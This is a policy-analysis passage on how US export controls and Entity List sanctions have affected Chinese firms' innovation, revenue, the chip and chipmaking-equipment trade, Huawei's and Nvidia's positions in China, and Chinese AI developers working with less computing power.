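Cao and colleagues trace most of the decline to the loss of American co-inventors. After a listing, the number of American inventors per patent fell by roughly 0.12, a large change given the sample average of 0.11. The number of European inventors fell by less, and the number from advanced Asian economies did not change significantly.

The effect on patenting depended heavily on whether a firm had worked with American inventors before. These percentages come from the paper's coefficients:

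| Firms | Change in patent applications |
|---|---|
| Entity List firms with earlier American collaborators | −19% |
| Entity List firms without them | +56% |
| Other Chinese firms in the same technology fields | −7% |
| American firms in those fields with earlier Chinese collaborators | −6% |
| American firms in those fields without them | +23% |

Entity List firms patented less on average because most of them had worked with Americans. Firms that had not worked with Americans patented more, as did the importers in the China Rule study. Much of the 56% increase came from firms filing in more years than before. Their applications rose by only about 10% in years when they filed at least one, and that rise was not statistically significant.

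Collaboration may be only part of the explanation. Firms with American colleagues probably also relied more on American software and equipment, so a listing would have hurt them more. The US Justice Department was also running its China Initiative, a campaign against economic espionage that made joint research riskier. The study compares firms within the same sector and year, which removes the campaign's effect on whole sectors but not its effect on particular firms. The data also record where inventors live but not who employs them, so some of the "collaborators" may have worked in a Chinese firm's own American laboratory, which would have been hard to run after a listing.

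Total patent applications barely fell at firms in the top tenth of their industry by past patents, adjusted for citations, but fell by 15% at other firms. Losses were also smaller in sectors where Chinese firms were closer to the American technological frontier or relied more on Chinese inventors. This kind of control therefore seems to do the least damage to research at the most capable firms, which are often the ones that worry the US government most.

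Some of the effects spread to firms that BIS did not name. Patenting fell in fields that draw heavily on the sanctioned firms' technology and rose in fields that supply it. The rise is consistent with induced innovation among suppliers, and the evidence for it does not depend on invoices from 2014. But the estimates for unnamed Chinese firms are less reliable than the main result, because the groups being compared had different levels of patenting before the sanctions.

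In the United States, total patenting in the affected fields did not change, but it shifted from firms that had worked with Chinese inventors to competitors that had not. The firms that had worked with Chinese inventors lost people to invent with, unlike American suppliers, which lost customers.

### How much the sanctioned firms shrank

A firm that is losing business may have neither the money nor the reason to do more research. *Effects of U.S. Export Controls on Chinese Firms* (Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa, 2026) found that, relative to similar firms, Chinese firms on the Entity List saw revenue fall by 58%, employment by 33%, total assets by 36% and cash by about half. The drop in revenue grew from 35% after one year to 82% after five.

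These falls are surprisingly large for a rule that limits what a firm may buy, not what it may sell. Albertson and colleagues suggest that the firms' products became worse without American parts, that customers avoided a risky supplier, or that the firms could no longer fill their orders. Sanctioned firms may also have moved business to new affiliates, which these data would not show. In that case, some of the revenue went to the affiliates and was not lost.

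Only 149 of the 1,227 Chinese entries on the list had enough financial data to be included in the sample, and each firm needed at least three years of accounts after its listing. Firms that closed quickly are therefore missing, so it is unsurprising that measures of firms' ability to pay their debts did not deteriorate significantly. The five-year figures cover only firms that BIS added before 2020, and most of the list's growth came later.

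The study does not measure innovation, but its results help interpret the patent findings. Earlier estimates for medicines and French exporters imply that a market 58% smaller would reduce inventions by 20% to 50%. Cao and colleagues found that patenting fell by 10% to 24%. Although the two studies cover different firms, patenting seems to have fallen less than sales. The need to replace American technology may have offset part of the damage, or the estimate of lost revenue may be too high.

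Research spending appears to have held up too. *Technology Sanction and Firm R&D* (Hayakawa and Yang, 2025) compares Chinese firms on the Entity List with similar unlisted firms between 2015 and 2022. The sanctioned firms' assets fell, and their research spending did not rise, either in total or as a share of revenue. Firms under the strictest licensing policy received more financial support from the Chinese government, while those under looser policies built up inventories. The government support may explain how some firms kept up their research as their business shrank.

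### Why the studies disagree

Most other studies of the Entity List find that sanctioned firms innovate more. Albertson and colleagues cite four such studies, including the one by Anwar and colleagues, which also found less innovation among American suppliers. *Trading Quality for Quantity?* (2025) followed 2,891 publicly traded Chinese manufacturers and found that those on the Entity List, or belonging to a group on it, filed about 28% more invention patent applications.

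| Study | Control | Years of data | What it measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | China Rule | 2000–2013 | Invention and utility patents filed in China | Up 41% |
| Cao and colleagues | Entity List | 2006–2021 | Invention patents worldwide, each counted once | Down 10% |
| *Trading Quality for Quantity?* | Entity List | 2015–2023 | Invention patents filed in China | Up 28% |
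| Hayakawa and Yang | Entity List | 2015–2022 | Research spending | No increase |
| Albertson and colleagues | Entity List | 2012–2024 | Revenue | Down 58% |

The breadth of the controls explains part of the disagreement. The China Rule covered a limited set of goods for military use, so an importer that lost access to an American lathe could still buy other American equipment and work with American inventors. The Entity List usually covers everything subject to US export regulations, and most Chinese firms on it face a presumption that BIS will refuse a licence. The financial effects of the China Rule were correspondingly smaller, with sales at affected importers falling by only 3.4% relative to the comparison firms.

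The studies also covered very different firms. The typical importer in the China Rule study filed a patent application about once every four years, whereas the firms in Cao and colleagues' sample averaged 31 a year before they were sanctioned. A firm that has done little research can increase its output by hiring a few engineers, while one already working near the frontier with American partners has more to lose and fewer easy improvements left. The split between Entity List firms with and without American collaborators supports this explanation, because both groups were measured in the same way within a single study.

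The effect on innovation also depends on whether a firm loses inputs or customers. Ma, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of the Trade War*, found that American tariffs on Chinese exports reduced both research spending and patent filings in China. Tariffs make it harder for Chinese firms to sell but do not stop them from buying American technology, so they shrink the market without creating demand for Chinese substitutes. This is an example of the market-size effect. An export control on one component creates that demand without shrinking the market, while an Entity List designation seems to deprive a firm of both inputs and sales.

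Timing may explain some of the remaining difference. *Trading Quality for Quantity?* includes patent applications up to 2023, after China had prioritized technological self-reliance for several years. The firms that Cao and colleagues studied joined the list by 2019, so their results are less informative about that period. But *Trading Quality for Quantity?* compares Entity List firms with all other publicly traded manufacturers, and the sanctioned firms were concentrated in fast-moving industries such as electronics. Cao and colleagues matched firms on their earlier patenting, which makes their comparison more convincing.

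### What a patent count leaves out

China IPR's *Using and Misusing Chinese Patent Data* (2026) notes that patent statistics reflect government incentives, commercial strategy and the design of the patent system as well as inventive activity. This is a particular problem in China, where local governments have paid firms to file patents.

China also grants utility model patents, which require a smaller inventive step than ordinary invention patents. *Transnational Ramifications of Elevating the Inventiveness Threshold for Chinese Utility Model Patents* attributes most of the country's low-quality patents to this category. Liu and colleagues count utility models together with invention patents, but Cao and colleagues leave them out. This could explain some of the gap between the 41% rise that Liu and colleagues found and the 10% fall that Cao and colleagues found. Utility models cannot explain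 all of the rise, because Liu and colleagues also found an increase in invention patents that were later granted in China.

The China Rule study compares firms in the same county and year, so a local subsidy paid for every patent would reach affected and unaffected firms alike and would not by itself bias the comparison. The subsidy could still enlarge the measured response, since it would give a firm that began research because of the rule a reason to file three narrow patents instead of one broad one. National support for military technology would be a more serious problem because it would favour the affected firms.

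*Trading Quality for Quantity?* shows that counting patent applications can be misleading. Applications rose by 28%, but the share that the patent office granted within 18 months fell by almost 4 percentage points, from an average of about 9%. A firm that once filed 100 applications and had 9 granted quickly would now file 128 and have about 7 granted quickly. The fall was mostly at state-owned companies and in fields that industrial policy did not favour. Quick approval is a crude measure of quality, because the office gives priority to industries the government favours, but the result suggests that many of the extra applications were weak.

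The trend is also older than most of the controls. *The Anatomy of Chinese Innovation* (Boeing, Brandt and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to compare the text of Chinese invention patent applications from 1985 to 2019 and estimate how much each one influenced the direction of later work in its field. The average influence of the important patents fell steadily, partly because there were so many more patents. In 2005, the average patent shared its narrow field and year with about 100 others. By 2019, it shared them with about seven times as many. The number of breakthrough patents still grew, but much more slowly than in the early 2000s.

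Public discussion often blurs the difference between more research and technological breakthroughs. Blanding and Wen (2026), in *How US Trade Sanctions Fueled China’s Innovation Surge*, warn that restricting critical technologies can spur the breakthroughs that sanctions are meant to prevent. Wen is also one of the four researchers behind the China Rule study, but that study counts patents, inventors and research spending and does not identify any breakthroughs. It leaves open whether the extra research led to lasting technological progress.

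### Reinvention and total innovation

Even good patents at a sanctioned firm may add little to total innovation. In the example at the start of this section, the machine maker spends $20 million to develop a controller, which raises its research spending and may earn it several patents. But a controller that did the job already existed, and the new one's only improvement is a saving of $1 million a year, worth $10 million. The research therefore costs twice what it adds. The American supplier has also lost a customer, so it has less reason to improve the original.

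The loss is larger if the engineers would otherwise have worked on something new. If the same team would have spent the $20 million on a new kind of machine worth $30 million, the export control replaces a $30 million invention with a $10 million one, for the same research spending. Such diversion is plausible because Hayakawa and Yang found that Entity List firms did not raise their research spending. If patents rose without more spending, firms either moved researchers from other work or filed more patents on the same work.

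Reinventing a technology can have benefits. A second supplier can bring prices down, and a team that starts again may find a better design. Liu and colleagues cite two historical cases with different outcomes. When Britain's trade with France broke down during the Napoleonic Wars, French firms adopted mechanised cotton spinning, with lasting benefits for French industry. British mills already had the technology, so France was mostly catching up. When China cut its export quotas for rare earths in 2010, industries elsewhere that depended on these metals innovated more. That research is more likely to have produced something new, since an industry that cannot get a metal has to find ways to use less of it.

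Patent data rarely show how much work is duplicated. Ma and colleagues found that patents from Chinese firms more exposed to US tariffs became less similar to American patents, especially the most recent ones. These firms may have been exploring different ideas, which would add variety to the world's technology, or they may have been learning less from the frontier. Text similarity alone cannot distinguish between these explanations, and it can miss duplication when a firm reinvents a product but describes it in different words.

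Cao and colleagues' results come closest to a worldwide count of innovation, because they cover both China and the United States. Patenting fell at the sanctioned firms and among other Chinese firms in the same fields, and it did not rise overall among American firms in those fields. Increased patenting by Chinese firms in supplying fields offset part of the decline. The study does not add up the gains and losses or include firms in other countries, but its results suggest that these sanctions reduced total innovation somewhat. The China Rule study cannot show whether total innovation fell in the period it covers, because it has no data on the American firms that lost sales.

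The AI chip controls combine features of both cases. Like the China Rule, they cover types of product, which gives Chinese firms a strong reason to develop substitutes. But the Foreign Direct Product Rule also blocks many foreign alternatives, and other controls restrict the tools needed to make substitutes. The reward for success and the cost of the research are therefore both higher than in 2007. Neither study can show which effect is stronger for AI chips, so the progress of Chinese chip makers is better evidence.

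## Whether rival suppliers take the market for good

If Chinese firms develop good substitutes for American chips and tools, their customers may keep buying them after the controls end. The world market would then be about as large as before, but the leading American firms would have permanently lost part of it and would have less incentive to do research.

### How a temporary loss becomes permanent

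Rival suppliers can take the market for good through design-out, in which a customer removes a supplier's parts from its products because it might lose access to them. Suppose a Chinese manufacturer saves $1 million a year by using an American component instead of a Chinese one, and redesigning its product for the Chinese component would cost $12 million. The firm sees a 5% chance each year of a cut-off that would cost it $60 million, so the risk costs it an average of $3 million a year. After subtracting the lost savings, switching is worth $2 million a year, or $20 million if the firm wants a 10% annual return, so it redesigns the product. If the threat later disappears, switching back would cost another $12 million and save $1 million a year, which is worth only $10 million. The firm therefore stays with the Chinese component, even though it would not have switched without the threat.

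Yangtze Memory Technologies (YMTC), one of China's most advanced chip makers, started to remove American technology in 2019, when no significant US export controls applied to the company. More than 800 people at YMTC and its suppliers worked on this full-time, according to a Nikkei Asia report that Gregory Allen cites in CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls*. Industry sources told Allen that Chinese customers now require some toolmakers to ship from outside the United States and keep American citizens out of their supply chains.

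The loss of a market can also become permanent because the rival learns to make chips at lower cost as it produces more. Suppose a Chinese firm that has made 100,000 chips can make the next one for $20,000, and this cost falls by 20% each time its total output doubles. An equally good American chip costs $12,000 to make, so the Chinese firm has little chance in an open market. A ban on the American chip brings it customers anyway. By the time it has made 800,000 chips, its total output has doubled three times and its cost has fallen to $10,240. It can then compete without the ban, unless the American firm has cut its own costs by selling more elsewhere.

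Software lock-in has so far protected Nvidia, because developers have to rewrite their programs to leave its CUDA platform. Once a Chinese developer has rewritten its programs for CANN, Huawei's equivalent, the same barrier protects Huawei instead. The Chinese AI company DeepSeek moved in this direction with its V4 model in April 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* (2026) reports that DeepSeek optimised V4 for Ascend, Huawei's line of AI chips, and gave Huawei early access that it did not give Nvidia or AMD. DeepSeek also published the model in formats that work with CUDA-based software, so owners of Nvidia chips can still use it.

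### Who sold chips and tools to China

*Throwing sand in the chips* (Bonnet, Ciani and Zaurino, 2026), published by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, is the broadest study of how trade responded to the controls. It uses monthly export data from January 2017 to August 2024 for 32 product codes covering chips, wafers and chipmaking equipment. It examines four rounds of US controls on types of product that took effect between June 2020 and November 2023, but not additions to the Entity List.

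The method extends difference-in-differences by also comparing China with the rest of the world. Suppose exports of a controlled machine to China rise by 50%, while exports of uncontrolled machines to China rise by 20%. Exports of the controlled machine have then risen by 25% relative to the others, since 1.5 / 1.2 = 1.25. If the same relative rise in the rest of the world is 5%, the estimated effect of the control is a 19% rise in exports to China, since 1.25 / 1.05 = 1.19.

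By this measure, American chip exports to China fell by 21.6%. The estimate is only weakly significant, and the true change could plausibly be anything from a 39% fall to no change at all. A second calculation, which uses only trade flows above zero and gives large ones less weight, puts the fall at 36%. American equipment exports did not fall significantly. Equipment exports from the other six economies rose by 66.2%, or about $11.45 billion a year, but the increase was very uneven:

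| Exporter | Equipment exports to China | Chip exports to China |
|---|---|---|
| United States | No significant change | −22% (weakly significant) |
| European Union | +139% | No significant change |
| Japan | +65% | −16% (weakly significant) |
| Singapore | +94% | +37% |
| South Korea | No significant change | No significant change |
| Malaysia | No significant change | No significant change |
| Taiwan | −38% | −26% |

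Foreign chip makers did not generally take over the sales that American ones lost. On average, chip exports from the other six economies did not change, but eight to ten months after a control they were 23% to 36% lower than they would otherwise have been. The fall in Taiwan's exports is consistent with the Foreign Direct Product Rule. Chinese producers may have filled some of the gap. China's exports of the controlled types of chip fell by about 18%, which suggests Chinese producers sold their growing output at home.

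The results are a poor guide to AI chips. The product codes group AI processors with ordinary ones and leave out complete computers. Nvidia's chips are also mostly made in Taiwan, so many may never have appeared in American export data.

### Controls expressed as a tax

Bonnet and colleagues also converted their results into export-tax equivalents. An export-tax equivalent is the tax that would have changed exports by the same percentage as the control did. To find it, they divide the change in exports by the trade elasticity, which is the percentage by which exports fall when their price rises by 1%. They assume an elasticity of 5:

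export-tax equivalent = −(percentage change in exports) / 5

The 21.6% fall in American chip exports corresponds to a tax of 4.3%, and the 36% fall to a tax of 7.2%. For other countries' equipment, the result is negative, which means a subsidy. It comes to 13.2%, or 4.5% by the second calculation. (One sentence in the paper puts the subsidy at 13% to 28%, which does not match its own tables.)

Simple division is accurate only for small changes. If the elasticity stays at 5, a price cut of just under 10% raises exports by 66%. The tax comparison can also make the controls seem milder than they were for the buyers they targeted. A 4.3% tax would have made every chip slightly more expensive, and a Chinese AI company that wanted H100s would gladly have paid it. The controls instead blocked the best chips and left most ordinary ones unrestricted.

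### How much of the equipment boom will last

Some of the jump in European and Japanese equipment sales was probably stockpiling rather than the permanent loss that American toolmakers fear. During 2023, the Netherlands and Japan were introducing their own controls, and Chinese chip makers hurried to buy machines while they could. A factory that planned to buy 10 machines a year for four years, but expected a ban, might buy all 40 in the first two. Exports to it would double for two years and then stop. A study that ended after the second year would find a 100% increase, even though the factory had bought no more machines than it had planned to buy over the four years.

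Bonnet and colleagues find that the increase in equipment exports after a control grew over the following months, and suggest that China may have changed suppliers for the longer term. Growing fear of a ban would produce the same pattern, and their data end too early to distinguish the two explanations. In July 2024 the heads of ASML and ASM, another Dutch toolmaker, told investors that Chinese customers would probably soon buy less, because they were still absorbing the machines they had.

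Chinese industrial policy could also have raised equipment imports. If the government was paying factories to buy the kinds of machine that the United States controlled, exports of those machines to China would have risen even without the controls. When Bonnet and colleagues allowed for changes in each country's demand for broader groups of products, their estimate fell from 66% to 37%, or from about $11 billion a year to about $6 billion.

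Some of the increase may not have gone to rivals, because customs data record where a machine ships from, not the nationality of the company that sells it. Allen compared the Chinese sales of Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA with the value of all chipmaking equipment that the United States exported to China. For every dollar of American exports, the three companies sold $1.10 of equipment in China in 2016 and $3.10 in 2024. They have expanded manufacturing in Singapore and Malaysia, partly because some early controls applied only to goods shipped from the United States. Part of Singapore's 94% rise may therefore be sales by American companies, which kept their customers even though the United States lost manufacturing work.

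The three companies' sales also grew faster in China than in the rest of the world in every year from 2016 to 2024, though the 2024 figure is an estimate. Allen concludes that the controls changed which tools China bought but probably not how many the world bought. ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, similarly said in 2024 that ASML forecasts its sales from world demand for wafers, wherever the factories are.

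Chinese toolmakers are the rivals most likely to keep any customers they win, but in 2023 they supplied only 3.2% of the world's chipmaking equipment by value. They had 9.6% of the market within China, or 15% according to the research firm Bernstein, and nearly all their products were for older generations of chips. Their research spending grew very quickly both before and after the 2022 controls, although the growth slowed somewhat after 2021. The controls may have slowed that growth by cutting off American components and expertise. Stockpiling of imported machines may also have hurt Chinese toolmakers by reducing demand for their products.

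ASML's extreme-ultraviolet scanners will be especially hard to replace. Analysts quoted in World Journal's *華為逆襲 今年AI晶片出貨將倍增*, a Chinese-language summary of Wall Street Journal reporting, expect China to take at least ten years to match today's technology.

### Huawei's chips in 2026

Chinese firms have gone further in AI chips. World Journal reports that Huawei expected to ship about 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, twice as many as in 2025, including about 750,000 from its newest series, the Ascend 950. According to Tom's Hardware, Huawei expected its AI chip revenue to rise from $7.5 billion to about $12 billion. Nvidia's data-centre business takes in that much in about ten days.

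Industry analysts consider Huawei's Ascend 950 roughly comparable to Nvidia's H200 by some measures, according to ABC News' *Nvidia's AI chip sales in China stall* (2026). But Nvidia now has better chips than the H200, and its best has about four times the computing power of Huawei's best. Even if all 1.5 million Huawei chips were as good as Huawei's best, they would provide only as much computing power as 375,000 of Nvidia's best.

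Huawei depends on the Chinese foundry SMIC, which makes its chips without extreme-ultraviolet scanners and gets far fewer working chips from each wafer than TSMC. China's chip makers plan to raise their output of advanced wafers from about 30,000 a month in 2025 to more than 500,000 by 2030. If they come close, the experience SMIC gains could make Huawei a much stronger competitor. Huawei is also trying to make up for weaker chips by linking as many as 100,000 of them into a single system.

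For now, Huawei has more orders for AI chips than it can fill. The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* reports that it recently raised the price of the Ascend 950DT, a version with faster memory, by 60%. Eric Xu, one of Huawei's rotating chairmen, said in September 2026 that the company could not meet demand even in China and so was not planning a large expansion abroad (Boursorama's *Huawei affirme que la demande en puces d'IA dépasse l'offre*).

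This shortage limits how much Huawei can gain from new American restrictions. The investment bank Jefferies forecast that the November 2026 remote access rule could reduce Nvidia's data-centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion in the following year, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026). Nvidia expects other customers to make up for the lost revenue. The forecast loss is about four to five times Huawei's expected AI chip revenue for 2026, so Huawei could not take over most of those sales soon.

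DeepSeek's plans suggest that software lock-in is weakening for running AI models but not yet for training them. The company intends to install at least 160,000 Ascend 950DT chips in a data centre in Inner Mongolia to run its models. DeepSeek and other leading Chinese developers still rely largely on Nvidia for training, though Xu expects many Chinese developers to start training on the 950DT in 2027. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors that Chinese AI chips are only two years behind and that neither the hardware nor the software is a problem. He expects a lack of factory capacity to remain the main constraint until 2028.

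### Nvidia's fall from 95% to zero

In October 2025, Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, said of the company's business in China, "We went from 95% market share to 0%," according to TechRadar's *Jensen Huang says Nvidia’s China market share fallen to zero*. Huang was campaigning against the controls at the time. Nvidia had earned $17 billion in China in its previous full financial year, and Bernstein put its share of the Chinese AI chip market at about 40% for 2025 as a whole, roughly the same as Huawei's. The 40% and 0% figures can both be right if Nvidia sold a lot in China early in the year and almost nothing by October.

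In June 2026, ABC News reported that Bernstein expected Nvidia's share of the Chinese AI chip market to fall to about 8% that year and Huawei's to reach about 50%. If Huawei's $12 billion is half the market, Nvidia's 8% would be about $1.9 billion. Nvidia made more than that from licensed sales to China in the October quarter alone ($2.4 billion), but it has since stopped those shipments, so Huang's figure of zero may be more accurate now than when he gave it. These market shares can leave out smuggled chips and chips that Chinese companies use in other countries.

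### American controls and Chinese policy

Huang blamed American policy for Nvidia's loss of the Chinese market, but Nvidia did not regain its position after the US government agreed to allow H20 sales again in July 2025 and H200 sales from January 2026. By then, China's government was discouraging purchases. Regulators privately told companies to stop buying Nvidia's chips, and Vice-Premier Ding Xuexiang reportedly warned large AI users that anyone who refused Chinese chips was a traitor.

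China has also held up deliveries. About 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter the mainland, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026). At about $27,000 each, they would be worth $16 billion, nearly seven times the licensed sales Nvidia reported for the October quarter. Either the count is too high or Nvidia had not yet recorded most of these chips as sold. Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University, told TechCrunch that China had largely refused to accept H200s before Nvidia stopped shipping them.

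China wanted to replace foreign chips long before the controls. A government plan in 2006 called for self-sufficiency in semiconductors, and a 2015 roadmap set targets for Chinese equipment. The state's main chip fund provided about $20 billion in its first phase and another $28 billion in a second phase that began in 2019. Allen points out that China also came to dominate solar cells and built a strong electric car industry without American export controls prompting it.

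This history shows that China would have supported rivals to Nvidia in any case, but not that those rivals would have won Nvidia's customers. Nvidia still had about 95% of the market after years of such policies. Allen himself accepts that the controls strengthened China's determination, beginning in April 2018 when the United States cut off the telecoms company ZTE. CSIS's *Balancing the Ledger* similarly concludes that the restrictions changed how China saw the United States as a supplier, and that trade in chips is unlikely to return to its old pattern. China's limits on H200 imports are also partly a reaction to American policy. Senior Chinese officials were insulted when Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that selling China Nvidia's fourth-best product would keep it dependent on American technology.

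How much of the loss to attribute to the controls therefore depends on whether the alternative is never having imposed them or lifting them now. If the United States had never imposed them, Nvidia would probably have kept many more of its Chinese customers, because it could have sold them its best chips and China's government would have had a weaker case for making them switch. Lifting the controls now would bring back far fewer customers, because China could still block the imports. Huang's figures are evidence of how much business Nvidia has lost to the controls, but they do not show how much it would regain if the controls were lifted.

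Chinese companies still seem to want Nvidia's chips. Several large internet companies each obtained about 10,000 H200s in recent months, and smugglers still find buyers. If Huawei's customers were already locked in, China's government would have little need to hold chips at the border. So far, political decisions in Washington and Beijing explain more of Nvidia's loss than design-out or software does. That could change by 2030 if Huawei's suppliers reach their production targets and Chinese developers learn to train on its chips.

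### American satellites after 1999

Export controls on commercial satellites provide a longer-term example. In 1998 Congress classified all satellites and their parts as weapons under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Commercial Space Industry and Launch Market*. The State Department took over licensing in March 1999. European governments continued to treat satellites as commercial products, which made it easier to buy from European suppliers.

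American makers' share of the world market fell sharply, although estimates differ. The Space Review gives an average of 83% before the change and 50% afterwards. An industry study reported by TerraDaily found a fall from a ten-year average of 75% to 45% in 2000. Issue Number One (2012) cites industry association figures showing a fall from 75% in 1995 to 25% in 2005.

A single year's share can be misleading because companies order so few satellites. In 2000, Californian manufacturers announced 13 orders for the main type of commercial satellite, and their European competitors announced 16. The Californian share was 45%, the same as the study's figure for the whole American industry. If two of the European orders had gone to Californian manufacturers instead, it would have been 52%. The figures for later years are more convincing evidence of a lasting decline.

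According to the Los Angeles Times' *Satellite-Export Curbs Hurting U.S. Makers, Study Says*, the 2001 industry study blamed the controls for most of the damage but also named stronger European competition. Satellite Today (2000) wrote that it might be impossible to say how much of the decline came from the rules. Some effects are easier to attribute to them. At the time of The Space Review's article, no Chinese operator had bought a satellite subject to the American regulations since they changed. Some European makers also advertised satellites that were free of ITAR restrictions, as CSIS's *The Myth of ITAR-Free* describes. To offer one, a manufacturer had to avoid American parts that the rules covered, so the controls also encouraged suppliers in allied countries to design out those parts.

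William Reinsch, who had once run export controls at the Commerce Department, called the market share "permanently lost" in Satellite Today's *Recovering From ITAR Possibly Tough for U.S. Satellite Industry* (2011). Congress had not yet relaxed the rules, so he was predicting what would happen after a reform. He was then president of a trade group that lobbied for access to foreign markets.

AI chips differ from satellites in ways that should make Nvidia's position safer, at least outside China. Europe already had experienced satellite makers that could take new orders, while Huawei makes weaker chips than Nvidia and cannot make enough of them. The satellite rules also covered exports to friendly countries, whereas the AI chip controls have mainly affected China. The abandoned Diffusion Rule would have been more like the satellite rules, because it would have given buyers in most of the world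 a reason to look for another supplier. The Foreign Direct Product Rule also stops TSMC from making controlled chips for Nvidia's Chinese customers, while a European satellite without American parts was outside American control.

Chipmaking tools are more like satellites. ASML and Tokyo Electron already make advanced equipment, and for years they could sell China machines that American companies could not. If the Match Act removes this advantage, Chinese factories will have fewer foreign machines to choose from, so Chinese toolmakers will gain customers they can learn from.

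## AI development and use where computing power is restricted

Until Huawei can make many more chips, Chinese AI developers have to work with far less computing power than their American competitors. According to *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing power, Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing in 2025 as two leading Chinese developers, MiniMax and Zhipu AI (Z.AI), combined. A shortage like this reduces total innovation if it stops developers from doing useful work and nobody else does that work instead.

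### What developers do with fewer chips

Developers need chips to run experiments, train models and serve users. Suppose one experiment uses 500 chips for ten days. A developer with 10,000 chips for experiments can run 20 at once, but with 5,000 it can run only 10, so testing the same ideas takes twice as long. A training run that takes 100 days on 4,000 chips takes 200 days on 2,000, unless the developer trains a smaller model. If each chip serves 500 users and the developer loses 3,000 chips, 1.5 million people have to wait, pay more or use another service.

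Research is likely to suffer most, because serving users brings in money. Suppose a developer has 20,000 chips, with 6,000 serving users and 14,000 running experiments and training. If it loses half its chips but keeps serving everyone, only 4,000 remain for experiments and training, a 71% cut. Experiments are the obvious place to save, since Epoch AI finds that they account for most of AI developers' spending on computing. MiniMax and Zhipu also spend much more on experiments than on their final training runs.

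Chinese companies must also choose between spending scarce computing power on better models now and preparing for future sanctions, according to RAND's *Full Stack* (2025). DeepSeek has done the latter by adapting its software to Huawei's chips. Feith, a supporter of the controls, testified that leaders at Alibaba, Tencent and DeepSeek have publicly described limited access to advanced chips as the major constraint on their AI ambitions.

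### Why better algorithms do not close the gap

Developers can improve AI by using more computing power or by finding algorithms that use it more efficiently (Barnett, 2025). So a developer with too few chips has a strong reason to look for better algorithms. In the example, if a new method halves the number of chips needed per user, the restricted developer can serve everyone with 3,000 chips and use the other 7,000 for research. A competitor with 20,000 chips and the same number of users can adopt the method too, which leaves it with 17,000 for research. The competitor then has 2.4 times as many chips for research as the restricted developer, down from 3.5 times, but it still has 10,000 more.

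When two developers use the same more efficient training algorithm, the ratio between how much they can train stays the same. If the algorithm halves the computing power needed for a given model, both can train twice as much, so a tenfold gap remains tenfold. Some methods favour the developer with more chips. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that much of the measured gain in efficiency may come from a few methods that save more as training runs get larger. One of them is the transformer, the design behind modern language models.

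A competitor can usually learn a developer's methods, because researchers change employers and publish their results, and others can reconstruct techniques from public information. Epoch AI points out that this copying goes in both directions and is easiest when a developer releases its models openly, as most leading Chinese developers do. DeepSeek trained its R1 model with about a tenth of the computing power that Epoch AI guesses OpenAI used for o1, the first reasoning model. But OpenAI could learn from R1, as DeepSeek had learned from o1.

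Distillation, training a model on the answers of a stronger one, helps a developer that is behind much more than it helps the leader. A model with 32 billion parameters that DeepSeek trained on R1's answers scored 72.6% on a mathematics competition test, compared with 79.8% for R1. One with 1.5 billion parameters scored 28.9%. Epoch AI concludes that distillation probably reduces the computing power needed several times over, but by less than tenfold. Distillation also requires access to the stronger model, which that model's developer can restrict.

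These shortcuts explain why Chinese developers reach the leaders' capabilities late instead of not at all. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives a high estimate of the pace, with the computing power needed to match an existing level of capability halving every two months. At that rate, a developer with a sixteenth of the leader's computing power needs four halvings, or eight months, to match a given model without adding chips, though the leader has a better model by then.

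The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, estimates that American developers have roughly a sixteenfold advantage over Chinese developers in computing power for training. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* reports that this should put Chinese models about 13 months behind, but that they are only six and a half months behind. IFP attributes this difference, roughly half of the expected gap, to distillation. If computing requirements fall at a steady rate, halving the delay is equivalent to reducing a sixteenfold disadvantage to its square root, fourfold. Distillation would then help Chinese developers as much as having four times as many chips. However, anything else that makes Chinese developers unusually efficient would also shorten the delay, so distillation may explain less of the difference than IFP estimates.

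### How large the restriction is

*How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) compares the performance of chips restricted by US rules with that of unrestricted chips. The policy change that made H200 exports possible reduced the performance gap from a factor of 23.6 to a factor of 3.54.

Del Sozzo and colleagues also found that the speed of Nvidia's best data-centre chips at 16-bit precision, a common format for AI, doubled every 1.43 years. At that rate, a 3.54-fold gap equals about 2.6 years of progress, and a 23.6-fold gap about 6.5 years. China held up most H200 imports and Nvidia has now stopped shipping the chip, so the larger gap may again better reflect what Chinese companies can buy. The study covers chips up to 2025, and Nvidia's newer Vera Rubin generation should widen both gaps.

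A company can compensate for weak chips by using more of them, but this takes more money and electricity. Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has computing power equal to about 81,000 H100s, draws 170 megawatts and cost $6.4 billion, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026). Epoch AI expects the site's cost and power use to double by early 2028 but its computing power to rise by only 74%, to 141,000 H100-equivalents. Horinger is one of China's largest AI sites, but a November 2026 Epoch AI report put it at about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, which implies that Colossus 2 has the computing power of about 1.2 million H100s.

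The comparison matters because a large training run needs many chips working closely together. But it is a poor measure of the two countries' total computing power, because Horinger has less than 2% of the 4.6 million H100-equivalents that IFP estimates Chinese companies can use in 2026.

### The 45% estimate

IFP estimates that the November 2026 remote access rule and the effort to stop chip smuggling together affect about 45% of China's AI computing power. *KI-Chip-Exportkontrollen* (2026), a German investment site's summary of press reports, divides this into 24% from remote access and 22% from smuggled chips. These add up to 46% because of rounding.

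According to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*, IFP's model counts Chinese-made chips, legal imports, smuggled chips and foreign cloud services. In October 2026, before the rule, IFP expected the total to rise from 4.6 million H100-equivalents to 8.8 million in 2027, and remote access alone to rise from 1 million to 2.8 million.

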